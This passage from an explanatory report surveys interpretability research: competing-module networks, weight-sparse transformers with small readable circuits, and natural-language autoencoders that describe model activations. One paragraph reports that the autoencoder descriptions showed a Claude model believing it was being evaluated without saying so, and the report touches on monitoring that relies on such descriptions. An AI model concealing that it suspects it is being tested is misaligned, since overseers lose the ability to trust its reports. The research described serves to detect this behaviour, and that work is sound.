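L = error + α (average of H(q) − H(average of q))

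where q gives the four modules' shares of the choice for one image, H is entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread, and α is a small weight. The first term favours a clear choice for each image, and the second favours using all the modules equally across images. If every image clearly chooses one module and each module gets a quarter of the images, the bracket equals 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, its lowest possible value. If every image chooses the same module, it is 0 − 0 = 0.

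The table shows results for photographs of 100 kinds of object. The second column shows how much the chosen module reveals about the type of object, up to a maximum of 1.39. For the last two columns, the researchers disabled each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the types that mainly used it with the loss on all other types.

| Network | Accuracy | Information about the type of object | Extra loss on a module's own types, second layer | The same, third layer |
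|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

Competition reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, as did the clusterability penalty. Similar objects used the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the competition never used the labels. But with competition, disabling a module in the second layer had hardly more selective effects than in an ordinary network. The effects in that layer were most selective with the clusterability penalty, which suggests that its clusters had somewhat specific roles, though one or two of the four modules handled most types of object. Competition had a clear advantage only in the third layer.

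The experiment also tested whether modules can work alone. When the network learned to prefer certain modules but kept all of them active during training, the modules still specialised. But they did poorly when only the preferred module was left active, because each depended on the others. So a module that responds mainly to one kind of input may still not work well alone.

These modules sort images into groups such as dogs and vehicles, rather than dividing the work on a single image into steps. The equivalent for (a + b) × c would be a module for each type of problem, and each module would still have to both add and multiply. Rossigneux and Haroun hope that chains of modules across several layers will eventually form whole circuits, but most of their experiments divided only one layer.

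### Networks with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead removed most of the network's connections during training. After every update, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until as few as one in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

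They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting it severely reduced it.

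The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket where two were needed. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure from the circuit is good evidence that the model's internals are understandable. A third circuit tracks the type of a variable in two steps, although nobody trained the model on those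 steps.

The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but closing a string uses only nine of them. Other tasks may therefore use the same parts, so a researcher would still have to check whether removing them harms those tasks. On harder tasks, concepts remained partly spread over several neurons. The three circuits the researchers explained by hand were among the simplest, and each still took about a day of work.

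A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test.

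The inefficiency of weight-sparse training matters less for a network that only has to learn arithmetic modulo 23. Researchers could train weight-sparse versions of the answer-only and valid-steps networks and work out how each one adds, relying less on masks. Sparsity alone might produce a separate adder in both, in which case training on written steps would contribute little. But if the two networks differed, the difference would be easier to interpret than one between dense networks, though it might not carry over to dense networks.

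### Reading ordinary models instead

Developers are unlikely to accept such drawbacks in their strongest models, so other researchers try to understand those models as they are. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from full explanations a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

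Anthropic's team has had more success with translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

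This method needs no human decomposition and leaves the original model unchanged, but its training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. As with probes, a description that mentions the sum 3 doesn't establish that the model used that sum. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main cases with other methods for similar reasons. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such descriptions, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

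Some researchers think ordinary networks are less tangled than they look. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, revisits an image model with a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this neuron as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. He reports that ordinary design improvements made at least 99% of the neurons in such a model's last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

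He calls this a working hypothesis, and it has critics. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped develop interchange intervention training, considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. If Cammarata is right, models trained only on answers may already be fairly easy to understand, and decomposition training would have less to add.
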